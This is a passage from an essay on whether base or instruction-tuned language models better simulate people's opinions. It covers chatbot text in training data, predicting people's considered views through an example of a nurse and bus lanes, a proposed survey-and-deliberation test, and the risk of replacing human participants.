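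Base models may also be losing what makes them useful as simulators. Kang's argument assumes that people wrote the vast majority of the training text, but chatbots now write some of the web, and developers such as the Allen Institute deliberately add instruction data to base training. The extent of this is hard to establish because, as Kang acknowledges, the text collections are enormous and poorly documented. Base models still have an advantage, at least in the Qwen family, where each generation predicted people better than the last, though they might have improved faster on purely human text. Training two otherwise identical base models, one on text from before ChatGPT and one on recent text, would show how much base models have already picked up the assistant's style.

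### What people do and what they would endorse

The right model also depends on the purpose of the simulation. To predict how people will vote or whether they will buy something, a simulator needs to represent them accurately, including their errors and prejudices.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know what people would endorse if they had better information and time to think. A tuned model may seem suited to this because its answers are already calmer and better informed, but they also reflect the standards of the developers and annotators who shaped it, which may differ from those of the person being simulated.

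Suppose a nurse opposes bus lanes because she believes they delay ambulances. If she learned that they don't, she might change her mind, or she might still object because she drives to night shifts when no buses run. Estimating her considered view means correcting her facts while keeping her priorities. A tuned model that favours bus lanes might give the same answer as the better-informed nurse, but it would also give that answer when simulating a driver or a shopkeeper. People may still disagree after learning the facts and thinking them over, so the model's uniform answers are not evidence of what they would conclude.

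Researchers could test this kind of estimate by surveying people, giving them relevant evidence and time to discuss it, and surveying them again. A simulator that starts from each person's first answers should predict the second ones, including cases where nobody's answers change. Passing this test would not settle who should decide, because even an accurate forecast of the nurse's considered opinion gives her no say over the bus lanes. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing participants with models can take away marginalised people's chance to shape decisions that affect them.
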